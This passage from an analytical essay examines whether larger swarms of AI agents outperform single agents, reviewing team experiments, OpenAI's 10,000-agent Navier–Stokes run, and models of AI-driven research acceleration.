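If communication uses so many resources, it matters which agents communicate with each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a single agent from four kinds of team. Independent agents work without contact, and a program collects their results. In a centralized team, a coordinator assigns the work and combines the reports. In a decentralized team, all members exchange messages directly. A hybrid team has a coordinator but also allows some direct contact between members.

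A coordinator reduces the number of messages agents need to send, but it has to read them all. If a thousand agents each send a 1,000-token report, the coordinator has to read a million tokens. Middle managers would reduce that reading, but each layer of summaries loses details. Genewein and colleagues' AI chief executive, who talks to every employee, would need either a huge context or many copies of itself, which would then have to coordinate with each other.

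AI firms could also grow by copying workers, which no human firm can do. In a 2025 essay on fully automated firms, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that such a firm could copy both its best employees and whole teams that already work well together. But the new workers would share the originals' experience as well as their weights, so their errors would probably be more strongly correlated than those of copies without that experience.

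Merging what separate copies have learned is harder. A reply to the LessWrong post *we are headed into an extreme compute overhang* points out that training a model on one task subtly worsens its performance on others. A developer therefore probably can't train a million copies separately and merge them into one model with all their skills. The averaged corrections that Genewein and colleagues describe may avoid some of this loss, because the copies never become very different from one another.

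Copies can become specialists through different instructions, notes or extra training. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) treats specialization as an alternative to adding more of the same agent. It compares agent systems with firms, which can gain from growth at first and lose from it later. Agents could also form a market, bidding for jobs and paying each other for results, so that no coordinator has to understand the whole project. A market works best when buyers can tell good results from bad ones, which again requires a checker.

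Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, think that AGI may arrive as societies of agents with greater collective abilities than any one model. They point out that major transitions in the history of life, from multicellular organisms to human culture, were highly social. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) responds sceptically to a similar argument in the journal *Science*, which reasons from humanity's collective intelligence to that of agents. The comparison with humanity is weaker when the agents are copies of one model, because two fresh copies know the same things, unlike a chemist and a lawyer.

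### Experiments on teams of agents

Kim and colleagues tested their five arrangements on six benchmarks with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every arrangement the same instructions, tools and maximum total number of steps, so each member of a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table shows the results for five of the benchmarks, with the teams' gains and losses relative to the single agent's success rate.

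| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, independent agents gained 2% and centralized teams lost 19%. The average effect of using a team was −0.3%, but the effect differed between tasks.

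The run records show why these differences arose. On a financial question, a single agent went through news and company filings in turn and covered each thinly. A centralized team assigned separate agents to regulation and news, filings, and operational effects, and the coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, so only the third had necessary work. Because the moves had to be made in order, the team could not divide them and used up its steps on coordination.

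Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, since there is less to gain and coordination takes just as much work. This is only a rough rule, because the best team did gain slightly on the office tasks, where one agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and their full statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it. No team had more than four agents, so the experiment shows how much the type of task matters but gives little evidence about thousands of copies.

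NTT Research, a laboratory of the Japanese telecommunications group, tested groups of up to 128 agents. Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes its "Flag Game", in which each agent sees a small piece of a hidden flag and the group has to work out the country. Accuracy rose with the number of agents up to 16, leveled off at 32 and then declined. In one typical run, 16 agents agreed on the right country, while 64 split between two answers. The larger groups did worse even though they saw more of the flag and used more tokens. They were worse at agreeing, because each additional agent could add support for a wrong answer as well as for the right one.

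The same laboratory tested mixed teams of eight agents. The best teams combined OpenAI's GPT-4o, which sticks more closely to its own observations, with GPT-5.4, which considers more alternatives. They beat teams built from either model alone. In another comparison, GPT-4o observers did best when they reported to a GPT-5.4 manager and much worse under a GPT-4o manager. The exact optimum of 16 applies to one artificial game, but the mixed teams are direct evidence that eight copies of one model can perform worse than eight agents built from different models.

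Software projects have long had a similar problem. Fred Brooks observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varies the number of agents that build a web application together. The tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents and then rose, while the total kept growing. These figures measure coordination overhead but not the quality of the applications, so they don't show whether the larger teams built anything better.

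### Gains from extra tokens

Some of the most impressive results for teams come from comparisons in which the team also used more computation. Anthropic's research product, Claude Research, uses a lead agent that sends others to search for different parts of an answer. Epoch AI reports that it outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test, and that working in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. It also used 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agent, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from having several agents.

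Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked for this problem in nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system had beaten a single attempt by one model. When the single model could also make several attempts, 53 of those advantages disappeared or reversed. Against baselines with several attempts or a matched budget, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. They also scored lower on average within each of the eight studies that had such a baseline.

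In an experiment on exam questions, debate scored 1.5 points below simple voting when both used the same number of tokens. Exam questions favor voting because every agent sees the same short text and there is little work to divide, so the result could be different for a months-long engineering project. Comparisons of complete systems also leave open how much adding agents helps. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) tests seven arrangements of GPT-4.1 on ten benchmarks, but the arrangements differ in more than the number of agents, and the paper does not claim to measure the effect of that number alone.

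The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving one agent three to five times the tokens (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 475*). For instance, a swarm of four agents needed about twice the total tokens of a single agent to do equally well. Each of the four used half as many tokens as the single agent, so in theory they could finish in half the time.

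If Ord's rate held up to a million agents, which is a long extrapolation, the million would match one agent given about 700 to 16,000 times the tokens. They would do in one day what takes a single agent between 2 and 43 years. That speedup is far less than a million-fold, but still enormous for anyone who needs the result within a day.

### Speed without ability

The futurist Ramez Naam is more pessimistic. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he accepts that more agents solve many problems faster, but argues that they add little "intelligence", by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, that gain shrinks very quickly as the number of agents rises and may stop altogether. He thinks forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains than anyone has measured, and that the gap becomes enormous when the assumed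 and measured trends are both extended to a billion agents. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents become much better at dividing problems. He adds that he would like more data and that new evidence could change his conclusion.

The formulas partly support him. When copies make repeated attempts, each tenfold increase in their number raises the difficulty they can handle by the same small step, and pooled judgments stop improving at 1 ÷ ρ. A test by Anthropic also shows how much the individual model matters. *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* reports that 45 agents shared a forum, searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and reviewed each other's findings. A team of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws, and an equally large team of the stronger Mythos Preview found 266.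 The test doesn't show whether adding Opus agents could have closed the gap, or how many it would have taken.

But speed and ability are less separate than Naam's argument requires. If an agent could solve a problem in 20 years of steady work, a swarm that solves it in a day has, for practical purposes, an ability that the agent lacks. Naam's conclusion is most convincing for problems that one copy would never solve, however long it worked. Many people credit OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result to a large swarm, but the result is hard to classify without knowing whether a single copy could have reached it with more time.

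Noah Smith, the economist who published the essay on his blog, raises a different objection in his introduction: he isn't sure how much the limits of swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving steadily. That is a fair point about AI in general, but it implies that the improvement would come mostly from better models rather than more copies.

### Whether training could change the results

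Most of these experiments used agents that nobody had trained to work as a team. In August 2025 Epoch AI described how Anthropic's engineers wrote the roles in Claude Research by hand, including how many agents to start for each kind of question. Epoch expected developers to replace such rules with training in which copies learn when to split a task, what to tell each other and how to avoid overwriting each other's files. It also thought most economically relevant tasks can be divided into parts that need little shared context, though it called the true share an open problem.

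Some of this seems to have happened. The management scholar Ethan Mollick had expected that people would have to design organizations for agents as carefully as they build companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), he writes that he was wrong, and that organizing work "is just one more thing AI can learn to do." Most teams' low scores on the hidden-profile test may therefore reflect a lack of training, especially since Mythos 5 did much better. But training can't remove serial work, and a model that has learned to coordinate well has probably also become better at working alone, so the team's advantage won't necessarily grow.

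Developers could also train the copies for variety. Lowering the correlation between errors from 0.1 to 0.01 would make 10,000 copies count as about 99 independent judges instead of ten, by the formula for effective votes. Different instructions or source material would lower it somewhat, and separate training would probably lower it more. Variety has a drawback if the specialized copies are individually worse or can no longer share everything they learn. The group also has to preserve the variety when it combines results. In an earlier experiment, Azhar and Warren found that blending several models' answers kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model. Nobody has yet shown how far training can lower the correlation among thousands of copies without making them worse.

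### A test for claims about swarms

A reader can test a claim about a large collective by asking for runs with the same model and total number of tokens but different numbers of agents. The total has to include hidden reasoning and everything the agents read from each other. One of the runs should use copies that never communicate and only vote or submit their answers to a checker. If these copies do as well as the organized team, the organization added nothing to the result. The time each run took is also useful to compare, since a team that only matches a single agent may still finish much sooner.

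Published experiments seldom give a team and its baseline exactly equal resources. Under a rule from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, a team's gain counts only if the baseline used at least as many resources. If a baseline used no more than the team and did equally well, the team showed no gain. By this rule, debate added nothing over the vote of five in the experiments by Choi and colleagues, because the debate included that vote and then used more resources. The Claude Research comparison is inconclusive, because the team did better but also used more tokens.

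A single agent is an impractical baseline for very large swarms, because it would need almost three years to use as many tokens as a thousand agents use in a day. A developer can instead compare the thousand agents with 500 that each get twice as many tokens. If the 500 do just as well, doubling the number of agents only saved time.

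## Reading the results of runs with thousands of agents

In September 2026, OpenAI set thousands of AI agents to work on unsolved problems in mathematics, and a group of about 10,000 solved one of the most famous. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives enough figures to show roughly how the agents worked together, but not how much the number of agents contributed to the solution.

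### What the agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. For a fluid that can't be compressed, with velocity u, pressure p and an outside force f, and with density and viscosity set to 1, they are

*∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f,  ∇ · u = 0*

The first two terms give the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves. The term Δu represents viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out differences in speed. The second equation requires the fluid to be incompressible.

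For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can. In their solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex forms that spirals inward, growing longer and thinner. The vortex spins faster as it shrinks, yet its energy stays finite. The terms of the equation become enormous but cancel so exactly that the force needed to balance them stays smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the proof has no immediate practical use because real fluids consist of molecules and can't form such a singularity.

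The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, accepts a proof of any one of four statements. A and B are that solutions always stay smooth when no outside force acts, while C and D are that they can break down under a smooth force. The agents proved C and D, which settles the problem as worded. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official wording, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled.

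Many mathematicians care more about the unforced version, in which the fluid breaks down by itself. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, calls the forced version less interesting and says mathematicians expect it to be much easier. In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved that the unforced equations can break down too. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they used AI heavily.

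### How OpenAI organized the agents

On September 1, after its researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and a few easier problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of various sizes and could message others in their group. Staff gave some groups statements A and B to prove and gave others statements C and D.

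One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that solutions to the unforced Euler equations can develop a singularity. Only the later group, which solved Navier–Stokes, had 10,000 agents.

After the Euler result, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. During the run, it also switched them to a version of the model that had been trained further. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and put these into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such prompts and finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. A weaker model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours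 to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion output tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. The totals for all the problems were 4.9 million messages and 300 billion tokens. News reports often give these larger totals alongside the winning group's 10,000 agents, which overstates that group's activity. Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, or $650 per agent. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave Quanta Magazine an estimate of several million dollars.

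### What each agent did

If 10,000 agents ran for all 88 hours, each wrote 13 million tokens, or about 41 per second. Commercial models generate text at close to that speed, so the agents may have been writing almost without a break. Each also sent 270 messages, about one every 20 minutes.

These averages are rough because the totals cover every group that worked on Navier–Stokes, while the 10,000 agents were only those in the winning group, and many agents joined late. If the Euler group started on the first day and the large group formed only after the Euler group had finished, the large group had at most 38 hours. If its members produced all the tokens and messages in that time, each would have written 95 tokens per second and sent a message every 8 minutes on average.

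The number of tokens per message is a more reliable figure, because it doesn't depend on how many agents ran or for how long. On average, the agents wrote 48,000 tokens for each message they sent. That is about 36,000 words, or an hour and a half of human thought at 380 words per minute. Members of a research department might contact each other about as often. The agents seem to have done most of the work by thinking separately, with an occasional exchange of results.

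The agents also can't have read everything the others sent. If all 2.7 million messages had gone to all 10,000 agents, each agent would have received more than eight per second. At 500 tokens per message, which is only a guess, it would have had to read about a hundred times as much as it wrote. So most messages probably went to a few agents each, or something filtered them. OpenAI has not published the length of the messages or who received them. The figures show that the agents communicated sparingly, but communication may still have been important, because a short message with the right idea can matter more than thousands of others.

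### Number of agents or strength of the model

The group that solved Navier–Stokes was about a hundred times as large as the one that solved Euler and used up to 176 times as many agent-hours (880,000 against 5,000). The larger group also worked on a different problem, used a model that had been trained further, and already had the Euler solution, so we can't tell from these two runs what the extra agents contributed. A thousand agents might have found the same proof just as quickly, later, or not at all. OpenAI reports that its groups varied in size but gives no results by size.

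The run limits how much serial work the proof can have needed. At 41 tokens per second, no chain of reasoning could be longer than about 13 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of the total. One agent writing all 130 billion tokens at that speed would need a hundred years. It would probably find the proof much sooner, because thousands of agents working in parallel must often have repeated each other's work or followed dead ends that one agent could have skipped. Nobody can say how much sooner without a run with fewer agents.

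Later results suggest that the model itself was very strong. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by the same model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that nearly every one came from a single prompt to a single agent, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Liu thinks many of the results, if correct, would be milestones in their areas. OpenAI was still training the model in September, so the single agents may have used a better version than the 10,000 did. Even so, a model that can produce such results with one agent depends less on having many agents than the headline figure suggests.

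Some evidence also suggests that organizing the copies helps. Liu describes Pharos, a system he helped build, which organizes copies of a model like a research group with a leader. GPT-6 Astra had failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a proved result in algebraic geometry, even with an expert guiding it. Pharos, running on the same model, found one in 20 hours without human help. In another of Liu's examples, a similar system called Danus took about five days to solve a combinatorics problem on which GPT-5.5 Pro had made no progress. Liu chose these examples to show what his systems can do, and the systems probably used far more tokens than the single models. The examples show that a well-organized system can get more out of a model than simply asking it, but they don't show that thousands of copies are better than a few.

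### What the computer checked

The Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof is about 230,000 lines long, and a computer checked all of them. Few people would have trusted a proof of that length if the agents had only voted that it was correct.

But Lean checks only what someone has written in Lean. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. And a correct Lean proof doesn't make the accompanying paper correct, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave a chatbot a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to translate this proof into Lean, the chatbot instead wrote a correct one, which Lean accepted.

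Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. For instance, one estimate in the written paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. The critics accept that Lean establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that it needs the same scrutiny as any other paper. Mathematicians at Fudan University have since given another proof, in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026).

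The formalization in Lean came after the agents had found their proof, which took 88 hours. During the search they may have tested parts of the proof by running code, but they must also have judged many half-finished ideas themselves, evidently well enough to reach a proof. A swarm working on a business strategy would have to judge its ideas in the same way, but it would have no equivalent of Lean for checking the final result.

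A proof can also show that a theorem is true without explaining why. Two weeks after the announcement, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians said they weren't learning much from the solution.

### What people contributed

OpenAI's staff chose the problems, decided when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, and carried ideas from group to group. They had assigned all four statements, so they did not pick the winning side in advance. It's hard to say how much their later choices mattered, but people changed the goals, the prompts and the model during the run, so "10,000 autonomous agents" is a misleading description.

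The agents could also build on earlier human work. In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa began developing a way to construct singularities by hand instead of by computer simulation. He and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, extended it over the next few years. Tao (2026) explains that the method repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow. The existing flow amplifies each correction until it dominates, before the next is added. Each correction needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many of these forces can add up to a rough one. By 2023, the two had produced singularities in a version of the Euler equations with a rough force, but the prize problem requires a smooth one. Quanta Magazine reports that both OpenAI and the pair of Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on this work, and Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

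Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent most of a year on the approach, with help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. By August 22 they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force, and published it about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster objects that OpenAI began only after information about their progress had reached it. In the statement Willison quotes, Buckmaster also says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions and got no answer.

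OpenAI agrees that a rumor prompted its effort, and recognizes the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, or that anyone accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. OpenAI calls the proofs significantly different, but Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution followed a method similar to the pair's.

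Even if OpenAI's account is completely accurate, the rumor gave it reason to think that at least one famous open problem was within reach, which mathematicians usually don't know. Willison suggests that knowing a solution exists may now be enough for a company to spend millions of dollars trying to find it first. A run that starts from such a hint is weaker evidence that a collective could find and solve important problems unprompted.

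### Questions for other large runs

The same problems of interpretation come up whenever a developer announces a result from a large number of agents. A reader can ask:

1. How many agents took part in the successful attempt, and for how long?
2. What did the same version of the model achieve with one agent, or with a tenth as many and the same total number of tokens?
3. How many problems did the developer try, and what happened to the rest?
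4. What checked the answer, and what exactly did the check establish?
5. What did people choose beforehand, and what did they add during the run?
6. What related work could the agents read, and what had the developer heard?

The third answer is incomplete for the Navier–Stokes run. The other problems used about 170 billion tokens, more than half the total, and OpenAI announced no solutions to them. But it took agents off those problems early, so the lack of announced solutions is only weak evidence of how hard they were for the model.

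The October release is easier to judge on this point. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the 722 manuscripts fall into 372 families of results. If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. The release involved thousands of agent runs, but nearly all the agents worked alone, so they did not form a collective in any strong sense. The benefit of using so many agents was that OpenAI could try many problems at once.

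The answer to the fourth question is worse for the October release than for Navier–Stokes. Liu reports that about half the manuscripts were unverified when OpenAI published them. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu and his collaborators also ran 11 of the preprints through a checking system, OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real. In every preprint, they found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked. OSVerify ran on GPT-6 Astra, the weaker model, so a strong model checking its own work can miss errors that a separate checker built on a weaker model finds.

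Other famous results fit the list less well. According to Tao, the unforced Navier–Stokes proof builds an approximate solution numerically and then shows that an exact one lies close to it, which is one of the routes mathematicians had expected to work. The people involved and the general strategy are known, but Tao doesn't give the number of agents. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what mathematicians can do with AI, but it doesn't show whether a large collective adds anything.

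Developers could easily answer most of these questions. In September, a group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result, as Constantin reports. If companies also published what smaller groups of agents achieved on the same problem, readers could begin to separate the effect of the number of agents from the effect of the model. OpenAI has already run groups of different sizes, so it may have some of these results.

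## Judging whether more AI researchers mean faster research

In the examples so far, the model that the copies run stays the same. The scenario becomes much stronger if the copies improve it. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, which can then look for still better algorithms. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and if each round goes faster than the last, it is called an intelligence explosion. Whether that happens depends on how much adding researchers speeds up research and how quickly the remaining improvements become harder to find.

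### The standard model

Forecasters have borrowed a formula from economists who study technological growth:

*growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)*

A is the quality of the algorithms, R is the research effort, and c is a constant. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much of the same work. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. With λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of research, but with λ = 0.6 it raises the speed by only 52%, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.4, each doubling of A cuts its growth rate by 24% if effort stays the same.

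While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI copies do the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A, because algorithms that are twice as efficient can run twice as many copies. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress accelerates if λ > β and slows down if λ < β. The table shows both cases, assuming the first doubling of A takes six months.

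| Doubling of A | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Third | 4.5 months | 7.9 months |
| Fifth | 3.4 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth | 1.7 months | 20.9 months |
| All ten together | 35 months | 121 months |

With λ = 0.6, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. The formula makes A infinite after 46 months, so it must stop being accurate before then. With the exponents reversed, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, but the algorithms still become a thousand times better in about ten years. Research by copies could therefore be very fast even if its rate of improvement keeps slowing.

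### Estimating the exponents

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but history gives some information about their ratio. If A and R have both grown at steady rates, the benefit of extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and λ ÷ β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. So if algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown, λ is larger than β.

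Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this argument to AI. It gives most weight to language models, where the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has halved about every eight months. The cost of running a model of given ability has halved about every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and lower profit margins account for some of the drop. Forethought estimates a halving time of six months for both, so efficiency grows fourfold per year. It measures research effort by the number of human researchers, which has probably grown more slowly than efficiency. It concludes that the loop is probably strong enough to accelerate. The first AI systems able to do all AI research could then produce far more advanced ones within months, even without new chips.

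Counting researchers leaves out the computing power they use for experiments, which can change the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that algorithms improve fourfold per year while the number of researchers grows 1.5-fold and computing power for experiments grows threefold. If only researchers drive the improvement, λ ÷ β is 3.4, far above the threshold of 1. If researchers and computing power get equal weight, the ratio for researchers alone falls to 0.92. With a fixed stock of chips, the loop would then slow down unless experiments needed less computing power.

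The rate of improvement is also uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, doubling about every 13 months, or about half Forethought's rate. Patel and Han used only public methods, and their largest runs used less than a millionth of the computation used to train GPT-4, so they may have missed much of what the leading companies achieved.

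### Experiments and training runs

Forethought discusses two obstacles to the loop. One is that a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once. If a laboratory has enough chips for a hundred experiments a week, adding a million copies of an AI won't let it run more. The copies can only choose the experiments more carefully, design them better and learn more from each result.

The other obstacle is training time. If each new model takes three months to train, a company can produce at most four generations a year, however many copies work on them.

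Forethought responds to both by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs. For example, a company that makes training four times as efficient could use a factor of two to finish the next run in half the time, and the other factor of two to make the model better. Progress could then keep accelerating, though more slowly than if the company could use the whole gain to improve the model.

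This answer is weaker if researchers can discover the best ideas only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that saves almost no compute at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers can't keep moving to larger scales where new techniques start to help. Extrapolating from past progress, which came while companies were building ever larger models, would then overstate what copies could achieve without new hardware. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months and the scale changes little in that time. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

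Two of the doubts that Genewein and colleagues raise in *From AGI to ASI* also matter here. If more advanced AI needs much more computation per copy, the number of copies may not rise with A, in which case the loop depends on each copy being a better researcher. If copies of one model lack variety, many of them will think of the same experiment, which lowers λ.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

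The standard model allows for diminishing returns from adding researchers but sets no upper limit on research speed. In the model, with λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers would work about 4,000 times as fast and finish a year's work in a little over two hours. But if that work includes an experiment that runs for a week, it would take at least a week.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, builds this limit into the theory, starting from the difference between goods and ideas. A country with twice the land, labour and machines can make twice as many goods by doing everything twice, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have achieved no more than one team would. Extra researchers help only if they can find different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine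 the results.

He calls whatever makes this possible "parallelization technology". It includes software that coordinates teams of agents, and simulators that let engineers test many changes to a factory at once. In his model, effective research effort is either the effort available or the effort that current parallelization technology can use, whichever is smaller. Once the available effort exceeds what the technology can use, extra copies add nothing until the technology improves.

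His model has three cases:

1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds, and an explosion is possible.
2. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
3. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

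Replacing R with usable effort in the earlier formula shows roughly how much this matters. Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and suppose the number of copies doubles with each doubling of A. If usable effort also doubles, each doubling of A takes 13% less time than the last. If usable effort rises only 1.74-fold, each doubling takes 5% less time. If it rises 1.59-fold, every doubling takes equally long and there is no explosion, even though λ is greater than β.

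Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a shortage of ways to use them. If so, historical data are little help in estimating the limit on how many researchers can be put to use, because their number has never grown fast enough to reach it. Forethought's comparison is still useful, because if algorithms had improved more slowly than research effort grew, the loop would not explode in Trammell's model either. But algorithms seem to have improved faster, so whether the loop explodes also depends on how quickly parallelization technology can advance.

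Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment records directly. This could greatly raise the limit on how much adding researchers speeds up research, but only once. He also thinks automation could speed up research without more copies, since each copy could develop better judgment about which research to pursue, and copies won't leave to found a competitor. Developers might eventually make copies more varied than human researchers, too. For now they are much less varied, and Trammell suggests that one Einstein working with one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins.

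### A scenario of copied researchers

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known detailed story of such a loop. In it, the models of a fictional company, OpenBrain, take over more and more of its research. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model that programs better than any person. Together they match 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed, yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI. By September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a better model, which surpasses the best human researchers and thinks about 50 times as fast. Algorithmic progress is then about 50 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the main limit is computing power for experiments.

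Research speed in the scenario doesn't rise in proportion to the number of copies. In March, the AI programmers provide as much labour as 1.5 million people, but research speeds up only fourfold. Most of the later increase comes from copies that are better researchers, so someone who thinks copies divide work badly could still accept much of the scenario.

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, but thought it somewhat more likely than not that it would come later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July.

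In November the group moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. Unless developers deliberately slow down, all of them now expect that in 2027 there will be an AI researcher so good that a company would rather keep only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

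Lifland and colleagues reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027. Extending what staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated futures that match the speedup of 1.7. The methods agree fairly well, but most of them start from data about the same company in the same year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues say a single report influenced them most.

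### A doubling at Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

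The main published measure is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The index also gives little information about messy work without clear answers. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion about the cause.

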